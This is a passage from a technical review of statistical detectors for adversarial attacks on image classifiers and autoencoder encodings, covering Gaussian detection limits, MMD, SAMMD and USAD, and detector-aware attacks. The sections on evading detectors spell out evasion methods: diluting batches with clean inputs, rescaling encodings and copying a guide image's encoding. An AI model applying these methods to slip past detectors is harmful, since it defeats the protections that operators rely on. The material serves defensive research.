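| The exact direction | 1.6 |
| The direction, but not whether the attacker adds or subtracts the vector | 2.0 |
| That the shift lies within 5 known dimensions | 2.6 |
| That the shift lies within 20 known dimensions | 3.5 |
| That the attacker changed one element, but not which one | 3.6 |
| That the direction is one of 1,000 on a list | 3.9 |
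| Nothing | 5.9 |

Even a long list of suspected directions is much better than no information. With a list of 1,000, the inspector measures the encoding along each direction and flags any value above 3.89. The element test works the same way with 400 directions, up and down in each of the 200 elements.

An inspector might recover the vector used in Creswell and colleagues' smile attack by running the same optimisation, or by averaging many encodings that contain it. However, clean faces also differ along the smile direction, so the attacker can hide a much larger shift there, as the class-swap example below shows.

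Blanchard and colleagues also consider more varied clean data, in which each observation is noise around a mean that can lie anywhere in a known convex region. The region's shape matters more than its size. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, is infinitely large but easy to test. If the region is instead the set of vectors with no positive elements, the shift needed for detection grows almost in proportion to √d, faster than with a single clean mean. An inspector of encodings may face a similar problem, since the clean means differ from photograph to photograph.

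### Why the norm matters

Two shifts with the same L2 length are equally easy to detect in a standard Gaussian if the inspector knows their directions or uses the length test. Under the element test, one can be much easier to detect than the other. The table gives detection rates for 200 elements at a 5% false alarm rate.

| L2 length | Known direction | Length test | Element test, shift in one element | Element test, shift spread evenly |
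|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 33% | 92% | 10% |

The element test easily detects a shift of length 5 in one element. If the attacker spreads the same length evenly over all 200 elements, each one moves by 0.35, and the detection rate is only 5 percentage points above the false alarm rate. Spreading raises the shift's L1 norm from 5 to 71 and lowers its L-infinity norm from 5 to 0.35.

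Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen (2022), in *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models*, work out how large a shift must be for reliable detection when the inspector knows how many elements may have changed but not which ones. If the attacker changes s of the d elements, the shift's L2 length must be roughly √(s · ln(1 + d/s²)) when s is below about √d, and roughly d^(1/4) when s is larger. For 200 elements, these formulas, which leave out constant factors, give 2.3 when one element changes, 3.3 when five change, and 3.8 when about 14 or more change.

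The same theory shows that a limit in another norm can be misleading. For shifts that may affect all d elements, reliable detection requires a size on the order of d^(3/4) in L1, d^(1/4) in L2 and √(ln d) in L-infinity. For 200 elements, that is about 53, 3.8 and 2.3, again up to constant factors. An attacker can hide a shift with a large L1 norm by spreading it over many elements, but can't hide one with a large L-infinity norm, because at least one element then changes by a large amount.

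To guarantee a 0.20 limit, an attacker has to keep the L2 length at or below 0.5. An L1 norm at or below 0.5 is enough, because the L2 length never exceeds the L1 norm. Under L-infinity, the attacker has to keep every element's shift to 0.035 or less, because 200 such shifts together have a length of 0.5.

These results count against Creswell and colleagues' hope that changing fewer elements would make their attack harder to detect. In the earlier linear model with one heavily weighted element, the L1 penalty favours a shift of 5 in that element alone, and the element test catches this shift 92% of the time. The L2 penalty favours a shift of 1.7 in that element and 0.17 in each of the others, and the test catches this shift only 8% of the time.

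These figures all apply to elements with a standard deviation of 1. If the elements vary by different amounts, the length r in the limit becomes the Mahalanobis length, which measures the shift in units of standard deviation. The attacker then has a reason to favour elements that vary widely. In the hardest cases that Chhor and colleagues construct for the inspector, the changes fall mainly on the elements with the largest standard deviations.

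### A large shift that leaves no trace

Suppose half of the faces are smiling and half are not. The encodings of smiling faces follow a Gaussian centred on m, and those of unsmiling faces follow one centred on −m with the same spread. The attacker adds 2m to every unsmiling face's encoding and subtracts 2m from every smiling face's encoding. This swaps the two groups' distributions and leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so any detector whose only input is an encoding flags attacked and clean cases equally often and has an AUC of 0.5.

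The shift has length 2‖m‖, which can be arbitrarily large. The earlier limit doesn't apply because it assumed the attacker added the same vector to every encoding. Here the attacker chooses the vector's sign according to the class, as Creswell and colleagues' attacker does.

The two-centre picture is realistic for some features. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) examined VAEs trained on images of simple shapes. Latent elements that encoded continuous features, such as position, had roughly normal distributions, but an element that encoded discrete features, such as shape, had a distribution with several peaks. Each image's encoding can still be Gaussian, because the peaks come from combining the encodings of many images.

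A real attack vector probably won't equal 2m exactly. If it differs by a vector e, each attacked group lands a distance ‖e‖ from where the other group was. The detection rate then exceeds the false alarm rate by at most 2Φ(‖e‖/2) − 1. For example, if the centres are 9 apart and the attacker moves every encoding by 10 along the line between them, the limit is 0.38, the same as for a fixed shift of length 1, because only the overshoot provides evidence. Creswell and colleagues' attack probably overshot, since the classifier was usually more confident about tampered faces than about clean ones.

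Unequal classes also provide some evidence of an attack. If 70% of clean faces are smiling, only 30% are smiling after the swap. When the two groups are far apart, the best detector flags every unsmiling face, which catches 70% of the attacked encodings but also flags 30% of the clean ones. If the classes are equal but the attacker only removes smiles, flagging every unsmiling face catches every attack but also flags half of the clean encodings. Neither detector would be much use in practice. The receiver would do far better if another source showed whether the person should be smiling.

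Even when encodings follow a single Gaussian, large changes to them can leave that distribution unaltered. If an attacker reverses the sign of every element of a standard Gaussian encoding with 200 elements, the encoding typically moves by 28, but the distribution stays the same. Buzhinsky and colleagues use a gentler change to add noise without making images implausible. They replace an encoding z with (z + εη)/√(1 + ε²), where η is a fresh draw from the standard Gaussian and the division compensates for the extra variance. With ε = 1, a 200-element encoding typically moves by about 11, and the result is still standard Gaussian.

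A shift that depends on the encoding can also be easier to detect than a fixed one. At a 5% false alarm rate, the length test catches 88% of encodings that an attacker moves directly away from zero by 2, but no test can catch more than 64% of those shifted by a fixed vector of length 2. The 64% limit therefore applies to an attacker who adds the same vector to every encoding and makes no further effort to hide, not to every attack of that length.

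### From a small input change to a large latent shift

An attacker who alters the photograph controls the size of the latent shift only indirectly, through the encoder. An encoder has a Lipschitz constant L if changing any input by a length of δ moves the encoding by at most L · δ. L describes the worst case over all inputs and directions, and most changes move the encoding less.

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 12,288 numbers in a photograph by 2/255 of the brightness range. A person would probably not notice, but the combined change has an L2 length of 0.87. With L = 10, the encoding could move by as much as 8.7, and the length test would catch most shifts of that size even if the direction is unknown. With L = 0.5, the encoding could move by at most 0.43. The same limit on pixel changes can therefore give an inspector a lot of evidence with one encoder and almost none with another.

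The earlier limit needs an adjustment here, because the latent shift differs from photograph to photograph. In a VAE, the encoder's random noise provides a limit that still holds. If the attack moves the mean of the encoding and leaves the noise unchanged, with standard deviation σ in every element, averaging over photographs gives

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ 2Φ(Lδ/2σ) − 1.

With L = 0.5, δ = 0.87 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.34. With σ = 0.05, it is almost 1, so it no longer guarantees the attacker anything. The encoder's noise hides small shifts, so they are less well hidden when σ is small.

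A small Lipschitz constant L also makes the attack harder. If the attacker needs a latent shift of 3 to change the decoded face and L is 0.5, the change to the photograph must have a length of at least 6. Spread evenly, that is about 14/255 per number, which a person is more likely to see. A defender may therefore prefer a small constant even though it leaves less evidence in the encoding.

Applying any of this to a real encoder requires knowing its Lipschitz constant, which is needed to convert a pixel limit such as 8/255 into a limit on the latent shift. Buzhinsky and colleagues mention research that uses Lipschitz constants as an indirect measure of a classifier's robustness, and note that it has received criticism, but they don't measure an encoder's constant.

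### Are real encodings Gaussian enough?

Creswell and colleagues assumed that their encodings followed the prior but reported no test of this. *Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates* (2026) explains that a KL weight below the standard value of 1 weakens the pull towards the prior, and Creswell and colleagues used 0.1. But the effect of the weight also depends on whether the reconstruction error is summed or averaged over the pixel values, which their formula does not specify. If it is averaged over all 12,288 values, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to about 1,200 with a sum, and the pull towards the prior would be very strong.

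Departures from the prior often help an inspector who has a collection of clean encodings. One example is the holes in the prior, which *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes as a primary issue with VAEs. A test fitted to clean encodings could flag an encoding in a hole that a test based on the prior accepts. The Gaussian limit therefore doesn't protect even a short shift if it leads into a hole.

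Some elements may also be irrelevant. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) plotted ten elements of the encodings of VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and found that most had collapsed. A collapsed element has the same distribution for every image, so it carries no information and the decoder learns to ignore it. An attacker gains nothing by changing it, and an inspector can leave it out of the test. If only 20 of 200 elements are active, leaving out the rest lowers the shift needed for even odds under the length test from 5.9 to 3.5. The paper also proposes a training method that showed neither collapse nor holes in these experiments, so its encodings should be closer to the Gaussian case.

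The Gaussian limit can fail for the autoencoders that Buzhinsky and colleagues used for faces and scenes, because these rescale every clean encoding to the same length. The rescaled encodings closely resemble draws from a standard 511-dimensional Gaussian, whose lengths vary only slightly. But an inspector who knows about the rescaling can flag any encoding with a different length, however small the shift. In their search, Buzhinsky and colleagues first shrank each encoding by 11% or 29% and then added a shift that averaged 5% to 11% of the original length, so the altered encodings were generally shorter than the originals. Checking the length would probably have caught most of them. An attacker who knew about this check could evade it by rescaling the altered encoding to the length of a clean one.

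Training an encoder to produce Gaussian encodings doesn't ensure that it will. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a method for training image encoders without labels that pushes their encodings towards a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. It argues that this distribution is the best choice when the later use of the encodings is unknown. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) found that the encodings do not have that distribution, and that the training penalty meant to enforce it can be small even when the distribution is quite different. In such a Gaussian, the length of an encoding is independent of its direction. The 2026 paper argues that length should depend on direction. If it does, a single length threshold will raise more false alarms for some kinds of image than for others.

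## Does examining many inputs together help?

Examining many inputs together helps when an attacker alters many of them in similar ways. A small shift can't be distinguished from natural variation in a single encoding, but across a group the shifts add up while the variation partly cancels. An alarm for the group doesn't show which inputs the attacker changed.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose again that clean encodings have 200 independent standard Gaussian elements, and that the attacker adds the same vector, of length 0.5, to every encoding. The best test of a single encoding catches only 13% of these attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. If an inspector instead averages 100 encodings, the average has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1, along the direction of the vector, so the attack moves it by five standard errors. A test in that direction catches over 99.9% of attacked groups.

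In general, n encodings that all contain the same shift of length r provide as much evidence as one encoding with a shift of length r√n. One hundred encodings with the same shift of length 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one with a shift of length 5. An inspector who doesn't know the shift's direction detects a shift of that length only 33% of the time.

The attacker can leave less evidence by varying the shift. The table shows how many encodings an inspector needs for a 50% chance of detecting shifts of length 0.5, at a 5% false alarm rate.

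| How the attacker shifts the encodings | What the inspector measures | Encodings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same vector, which the inspector knows | Average along the vector | 11 |
| Always adds the same vector, which the inspector doesn't know | Length of the average | 140 |
| Adds or subtracts a known vector at random | Spread along the vector | 100 |
| Picks a new random direction each time within 20 known dimensions | Spread within those dimensions | 1,700 |
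| Picks a new random direction each time in all 200 dimensions | Lengths of the encodings | 17,000 |

An attacker who reuses a single vector therefore saves computation but is easier to detect with this kind of test than one who computes a new perturbation for every input. The last row probably overstates how well an attacker can hide, because random directions rarely change the output, and the directions useful to an attacker may have much in common.

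In Creswell and colleagues' smile attack, the attacker adds the vector to some faces and subtracts it from others, so their effects on the average can cancel. In the earlier example with two class centres 9 units apart, moving every encoding 10 units towards the other class's centre leaves the average unchanged but puts each cluster 1 unit too far from the midpoint. In a group of 100, the average distance from the midpoint rises by ten standard errors. If the attacker moved every encoding by exactly 9 units, no test could detect the swap, however large the group.

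Mixing in clean inputs also helps the attacker. If only one encoding in ten contains the fixed vector, the average moves by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the inspector needs about 100 times as many encodings.

### The two-sample test and MMD

In practice, the inspector doesn't know the clean distribution but may have a reference set of clean encodings. A two-sample test compares this set with a batch of new inputs, the queries, to check whether both could come from the same distribution. Hotelling's T² test compares only the averages of the two sets, so it would miss the overshooting smile attack.

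Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also responds to differences in spread and shape. It considers a large family of functions and finds the one whose average value differs most between the two sets. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points, defines the family and makes the calculation simple. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/b₀²), the same function as in Feinman and colleagues' density score, with bandwidth b₀. Then

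MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different members of the reference set, and y and y′ are different queries.

Suppose the reference encodings are the numbers 0 and 1, the queries are 3 and 4, and the bandwidth is 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.37, and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.005, so MMD² is 0.73. If both sets came from the same distribution, points would on average be as similar across sets as within them, so MMD² would usually be close to zero.

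To decide how large a value is suspicious, the inspector can use a permutation test:

1. Compute MMD² for the real reference set and the real queries.
2. Pool all the encodings, shuffle them, and divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the new sets, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Flag the batch if the real value is among the highest 5%.

If all the inputs are clean, the real division is one more random division, so its value has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This guarantee requires the inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution, but unlike Creswell and colleagues' test against the prior, it doesn't require Gaussian encodings.

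Very small sets can't provide enough evidence. Three reference encodings and three queries can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two sets gives the same MMD². Even the most extreme result therefore has a 2 in 20, or 10%, probability of arising by chance. With four of each, the probability is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

### From pixels to encodings

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using MMD to detect attacks. They argued that attacked inputs of a given class must differ in distribution from the training data for that class, or the model would classify them correctly. But the inspector doesn't know the true classes, and the exact class swap leaves the overall mixture unchanged.

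The test ran directly on the inputs, which were handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. Fifty attacked inputs were often enough to detect the fast gradient and saliency map attacks.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own, stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it. The test failed to detect groups of 100 attacked images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even on a group of 10,000, the entire test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

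MMD may have failed on pixels because the changes were so small. In the same study, attacks on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network had an average L2 size of about 0.17. Two unrelated photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart in L2 distance. Such small changes barely affect the distances between images, and a Gaussian kernel uses only those distances.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) identified three problems with the earlier use of the test, and its detector, SAMMD, addresses each of them:

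- A Gaussian kernel on pixels can't represent the relevant differences well, so SAMMD compares features from a trained network.
- Earlier work did not tune the kernel for detection, so SAMMD chooses kernel parameters that maximise the chance of detecting a difference.
- Attacked inputs may depend on one another, which violates the assumption behind ordinary shuffling. SAMMD instead uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence.

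These changes made a large difference. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in tests on CIFAR-10, SAMMD detected every group of 30 images attacked with projected gradient descent. SAMMD needed another 30 attacked images to tune its kernel.

### USAD: spread and stability

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that MMD on learned features still weakens quickly as batches get smaller. In one test, its detection rate fell from 91% with 100 attacked images to 59% with 20. They attribute this to MMD comparing mainly average features, while attacked images may differ more in the spread and stability of their features. Their detector, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), measures these two properties directly.

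The global statistic, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets of encodings. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is one minus the average similarity between its members. If the average similarity is 0.9 among clean encodings and 0.6 among queries, the spreads are 0.1 and 0.4, and the statistic is 0.09.

The local statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how much each image's encoding fluctuates when the image changes slightly. The detector makes 200 copies of each image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting encodings. It then uses MMD to compare the matrices of clean and query images. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, where Zhou and colleagues expect encodings to be less stable.

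USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for their correlation on clean data, and sets its threshold with a permutation test. With 100 shuffles, it flags a batch if at most four produce a value as high as that of the unshuffled data.

An artificial example with two-dimensional data supports this distinction between the two statistics. Spreading the queries further apart raised only the global statistic, while moving them closer to the boundary raised only the local one.

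The global statistic has an important weakness against attacks on encodings in transit. Adding the same vector to every encoding in a batch leaves the distances between them unchanged, so comparing their spreads directly can't detect the change, but MMD can. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD does not target pure shifts in the average, and suggest adding MMD to detect them. But when they added it, detection of projected gradient descent at 1/255 fell from 77% to 61%, because MMD contributed little evidence about these weak attacks.

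### Batch size and the adaptive attack

Zhou and colleagues varied the batch size from 80 images down to 10 and the L-infinity budget from 8/255 down to 1/255. They included only attacks that fooled the classifier. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for batches in which every image was attacked using projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels.

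| Test | 10 images, unaware attacker | 10 images, aware attacker | 50 images, unaware attacker | 50 images, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | – | 83% | – |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | – | 100% | – |
| Local statistic | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Global statistic | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The global statistic alone was enough to detect the detector-unaware attacker, even with 10 images. The detector-aware attacker maximised the classifier's error minus the detection statistic, which reduced the global statistic's detection rate from 100% to 19%. USAD remained much more effective because the attacker also had to keep the encodings stable under noise.

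However, this attack took only five steps. In another test, a detector-aware Carlini–Wagner attack took 200 steps and kept the average L2 size of the perturbations to 0.072. USAD caught only 45% of batches of 50, and a recent detector that judges images one at a time caught none of the attacked images. Kaya and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can cut SAMMD's detection rate to about 1% with 100 images by matching an attacked set's features to those of clean data.

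### Results at the smallest budgets

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, USAD detected at least 97% of batches of 50 inputs in which every input was attacked, when the perturbation budget was 4/255 or more. At smaller budgets, its performance depended heavily on the attack and the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 |
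|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Basic iterative | 22% | 99% | 20% | 63% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 85% | 64% | 98% |
| Fast gradient | 81% | 84% | 14% | 31% |
| Projected gradient descent | 66% | 93% | 22% | 81% |

At 1/255, SAMMD detected only 15% to 19% of batches on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 11% on ImageNet, and 5% is no better than its false alarm rate. But on a vision transformer, a different type of network, USAD detected every ImageNet batch even at 1/255.

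The figures also vary between experiments by more than their reported error margins. For projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, USAD's detection rate is 93% in the main results but 78% in two later comparisons that also used batches of 50.

Selecting only successful attacks may make detection easier. If a perturbation of 1/255 can change the classifier's prediction, the original image was probably close to the decision boundary. A batch containing only such images may look unusual even before the attack. Testing the unaltered originals would show how much of the evidence comes from the perturbation.

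The results were similar under other norms. USAD detected L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 almost perfectly once the budget reached about 0.25. It also caught nearly all batches in which the attacker changed only 10 pixels per image.

### Hiding among clean inputs

An attacker can weaken the evidence by sending clean inputs alongside attacked ones. With a budget of 4/255 and 50 images per batch, USAD caught 90% of batches when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were attacked. The global statistic alone caught 78% of batches at the 20% level, so combining the statistics can also reduce detection.

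Larger batches compensate only partly. The table gives USAD's detection rates at a much larger perturbation budget, 8/255, with a reference set of 100 clean images.

| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 1% of the queries were attacked, the detection rate never exceeded 9%, little more than the false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues explain that detecting an attacked share half as large requires about four times the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m the number of queries. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries increases the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. The inspector therefore needs a larger reference set as well as larger batches.

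An attacker could also send one altered input to each of many receivers, so none of them would have a group to test unless they pooled their data.

### An alarm without a culprit

Grosse and colleagues wrote that the main limitation of statistical tests is that they can't identify which individual inputs were attacked. If 5 of the 50 inputs in a flagged batch are attacked, rejecting the batch also rejects 45 clean ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier with an extra category for attacked inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by slowing traffic from the source, running more demanding checks or calling in a person. Their statistics can also rank the inputs by how much each contributed to the alarm, but the false alarm guarantee doesn't cover this ranking.

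The limitation matters less when the inputs come as a group, as video frames do. Zhou and colleagues treated 40 frames from a video as one batch and compared them with clean frames of the same class of action. In a test that started from only 65 videos, they detected 81.5% of attacked videos with no false alarms. But consecutive frames are not independent, so the usual guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

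### Harmless changes can raise the alarm

A two-sample test detects a difference in distribution, whatever its cause. If a receiver's reference set contains equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces, a batch of passport photographs could trigger an alarm because almost nobody in it is smiling. Kaya and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing reference images with the same mix of predicted classes as the queries. But matching the mix also discards evidence of an attack that only removes smiles, because a change in the mix is one of the clearest signs of that attack.

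Zhou and colleagues tested a mild, harmless shift using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten categories. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the local statistic flagged 8% of these clean batches and the global statistic flagged 10%. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, both statistics still flagged over 99% of batches attacked with projected gradient descent at 4/255.

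That result covers one mild shift and batches in which every image is attacked. At 1/255, or with only a few attacked images in the batch, the evidence of an attack may be no stronger than that of a harmless change. Larger samples don't solve this, because they also make the test more sensitive to harmless differences. Zhou and colleagues propose testing whether a difference exceeds an acceptable size instead of whether any difference exists. The inspector would then have to choose that size, and an attacker could stay below it.

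## Do the detectors survive an attacker who knows about them?

Most detectors fail against an attacker who knows about them. When researchers designed attacks to target a detector's score, the attacks usually fooled both the model and the detector, and on small colour photographs the changes were still too small for people to notice. Some detectors do force the attacker to make a larger change, and a few recent ones still caught a substantial share of the attacks in their designers' own tests.

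### Adding the detector to the attacker's goal

A detector-aware attacker usually combines the size of the change, the model's answer and the detector's score in one quantity, then searches for the input that minimises it:

size of the change + c · (classifier term + detector term).

The classifier term shrinks as the model gets closer to predicting the wrong answer. The detector term shrinks as the detector's score falls, and it can stop at zero once the score is safely below the threshold. The weight c determines how much extra distortion the attacker accepts to make the attack succeed. In a norm-bounded attack, the size of the perturbation has a fixed limit, and the attacker minimises the other two terms within it.

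Suppose an encoding has two elements and starts at (0, 0), and the model's answer changes when z₁ + 2z₂ reaches 5. The shortest shift that changes the answer is (1, 2), which has an L2 length of 2.2. A detector that flags any encoding with z₂ above 1 catches this shift but misses (3, 1), which also brings the total to 5. That shift has a length of 3.2, so evading the detector requires about 41% more distortion.

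If the detector also flagged any encoding with z₁ above 1, it would accept totals only up to 3, and no attack could succeed. A detector therefore stops attackers who know about it only if it flags every encoding they can reach that produces a wrong answer. Real encodings have hundreds or thousands of elements, so attackers have many more ways around a detector than in this example.

### Density and dropout variance

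Feinman and colleagues had combined two scores, density in the last hidden layer and variance under dropout. Carlini and Wagner attacked each one separately.

On CIFAR-10, flagging low-density images failed even against attackers who ignored density. For each test image, Carlini and Wagner found a nearby adversarial image and compared the two densities. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had the higher density, so it looked more typical than the original.

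Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where density fell for most attacked images. Their attacks made larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest change that works, and this probably explains part of the disagreement. The two studies may also have used different networks.

On MNIST, the density detector caught attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The attack that was designed to evade it required each altered digit to have a higher density than half of the training digits. This attack succeeded, but the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, or from about 7% to 14% of the brightness range for a typical pixel. People begin to notice changes of that size. Carlini and Wagner suggest that density works better on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar classifiers were already known to be harder to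 attack on that dataset.

Dropout variance did better, catching 75% of unaware attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught the first detector-aware attack 60% of the time, but this was because of a flaw in the attack. The variance score depends on the network's output probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced the terms.

The next attack searched for a change that made many randomly thinned versions of the network choose the same wrong class, since versions that agree have a low variance. It did not use the variance score in its calculation, and it succeeded 98% of the time. It should also work against mutual information, because that score measures disagreement between the versions too.

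The table gives the average L2 distortion that five of the study's ten detectors forced on a detector-aware attacker.

| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | To evade the detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra category for attacked inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.1 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.1 |
| Separate network that reads an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 |
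| Density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |

Reading the hidden layers gave no special protection. An attacker who knew about the separate network that reads an inner layer needed only a third more distortion to evade it. Another detector, which applied principal component analysis to the hidden layers, failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, its first stage detected 56% of their attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images.

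### What is the extra distortion worth?

The value of the extra distortion depends on what limits the attacker. If the change only has to be invisible to a person, the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 gives no protection. An L2 distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values is about 5/255 each, which Carlini and Wagner describe as still entirely imperceptible. The increase on MNIST gives some protection because the altered digits start to look wrong.

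The increase matters more when the size of the attacker's changes is limited. If changes cannot exceed 0.5, an attack that needs 0.2 succeeds and one that needs 1.1 fails. A second detector can set such a limit. In the Gaussian example with a fixed shift, increasing the shift from 2 to 3 raises the best possible detection rate from 64% to 91%, at a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that attackers can evade only with longer shifts could therefore help another detector that measures length. But Carlini and Wagner measured the increase for changes to pixels, and the factor of five may not apply to an attacker who alters encodings in transit.

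They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. Dropout draws new random numbers for every input, so even an attacker who knows all the parameters doesn't know which version of the network will process the image. The attack has to work on nearly all versions, which makes it almost as hard as attacking a network whose parameters are unknown.

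### Confident, certain and wrong

Dropout makes uncertainty awkward to attack because the score changes erratically from one input to the next. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, avoided the problem by attacking a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies smoothly. They searched for the smallest L2 change δ that made the classifier give the wrong answer under two conditions:

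confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x).

They call the results high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples. The attack always changed the classifier's prediction, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948.

To measure how much more perturbation the low-uncertainty condition requires, they repeated the attack without it. On a task that separates the digits 1 and 9, the average perturbation was 0.053 either way. Adding the condition raised the average only from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3 and 8, and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam email. Inputs that meet one of the attack's two conditions probably meet the other most of the time, because an input that moves well into the other class's region also approaches that class's training examples, so confidence rises and uncertainty falls.

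Making the classifier label trousers as ankle boots took an average perturbation of 0.194, ten times the average for the task with sandals and sneakers.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used to create them. It misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Carlini–Wagner attacks computed on an ordinary network changed fewer of its answers, and it was generally less confident when it got those inputs wrong. A detector that flags high uncertainty would therefore have been more useful against the Carlini–Wagner attacks than against the attacks built to evade it.

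They conclude that such measures cannot serve as a defence, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. All the tasks had two classes, the attack used a Gaussian process optimised on only 750 examples, and the results for the Bayesian network are distributions of scores, with no detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. The attack also set no lower limit on uncertainty, so a rule that also flags unusually low uncertainty, as Malinin and Gales suggested, might have caught some of the altered inputs, although an attacker who knew about that rule could add a lower limit.

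### Copying the encoding of a genuine image

Density and distance scores assume that attacked encodings lie where clean encodings are rare. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already shown that this need not be so. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, and altered the source until its encoding φ in a chosen layer resembled the guide's:

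minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_guide)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x_source‖∞ ≤ 10/255.

Like Kos and colleagues' latent attack on VAEs, this attack aims at the encoding of another image, called the guide, but it attacks an ordinary image classifier. Its formula doesn't include the label, yet the predicted class still changed. For 100 random pairs of photographs on CaffeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, the prediction never matched the source image's class, and it matched the guide's in 95% of cases.

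Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered encodings looked unusual. In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, the altered encoding and the guide's encoding shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases and at least two in 95%. They also fitted a Gaussian to genuine encodings near the guide. The altered encodings matched it well, unlike encodings from an attack that aimed only at a wrong label.

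Attacks that ignore the encoding therefore push it off the distribution as a side effect, and an attacker can avoid this by targeting the encoding directly. Carlini and Wagner reached a similar conclusion after testing ten detectors, finding no known intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

The results also suggest that an inspector whose reference set includes the guide could catch this attack by flagging near-duplicates. The altered encoding was often much closer to the guide's encoding than genuine encodings of that class are to their nearest neighbours. An attacker can avoid this check by using a private photograph as the guide.

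The other way is to look at earlier layers. For each layer, the table shows how much of the original distance between source and guide remained after an attack aimed at that layer.

| Limit on each pixel value | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 66% | 12% |
| 25/255 | 45% | 5% |

With perturbations limited to 10/255, even an attacker who targeted the early layer moved its encoding only a third of the way to the guide's. When the attacker targeted the last hidden layer, images reconstructed from the early layers still resembled the source. A detector that compares layers, such as Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method, might detect this mismatch. An attacker could target several layers at once, but would probably match the guide less closely at each one.

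This defence works only when the attacker alters the photograph. An attacker who can replace encodings in transit can send the encoding of a genuine image without doing any search.

Representation matching was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to relax the limit on the perturbation until traces of the guide image became visible. Most tests of detectors use small images like these, so the attack may be less effective against detectors in their published tests than on full-size photographs.

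The weakness seems to come partly from the structure of deep networks, because networks with random parameters, untrained on photographs, allowed similar matches. If so, better training data alone would not remove it.

### When the attacker knows less

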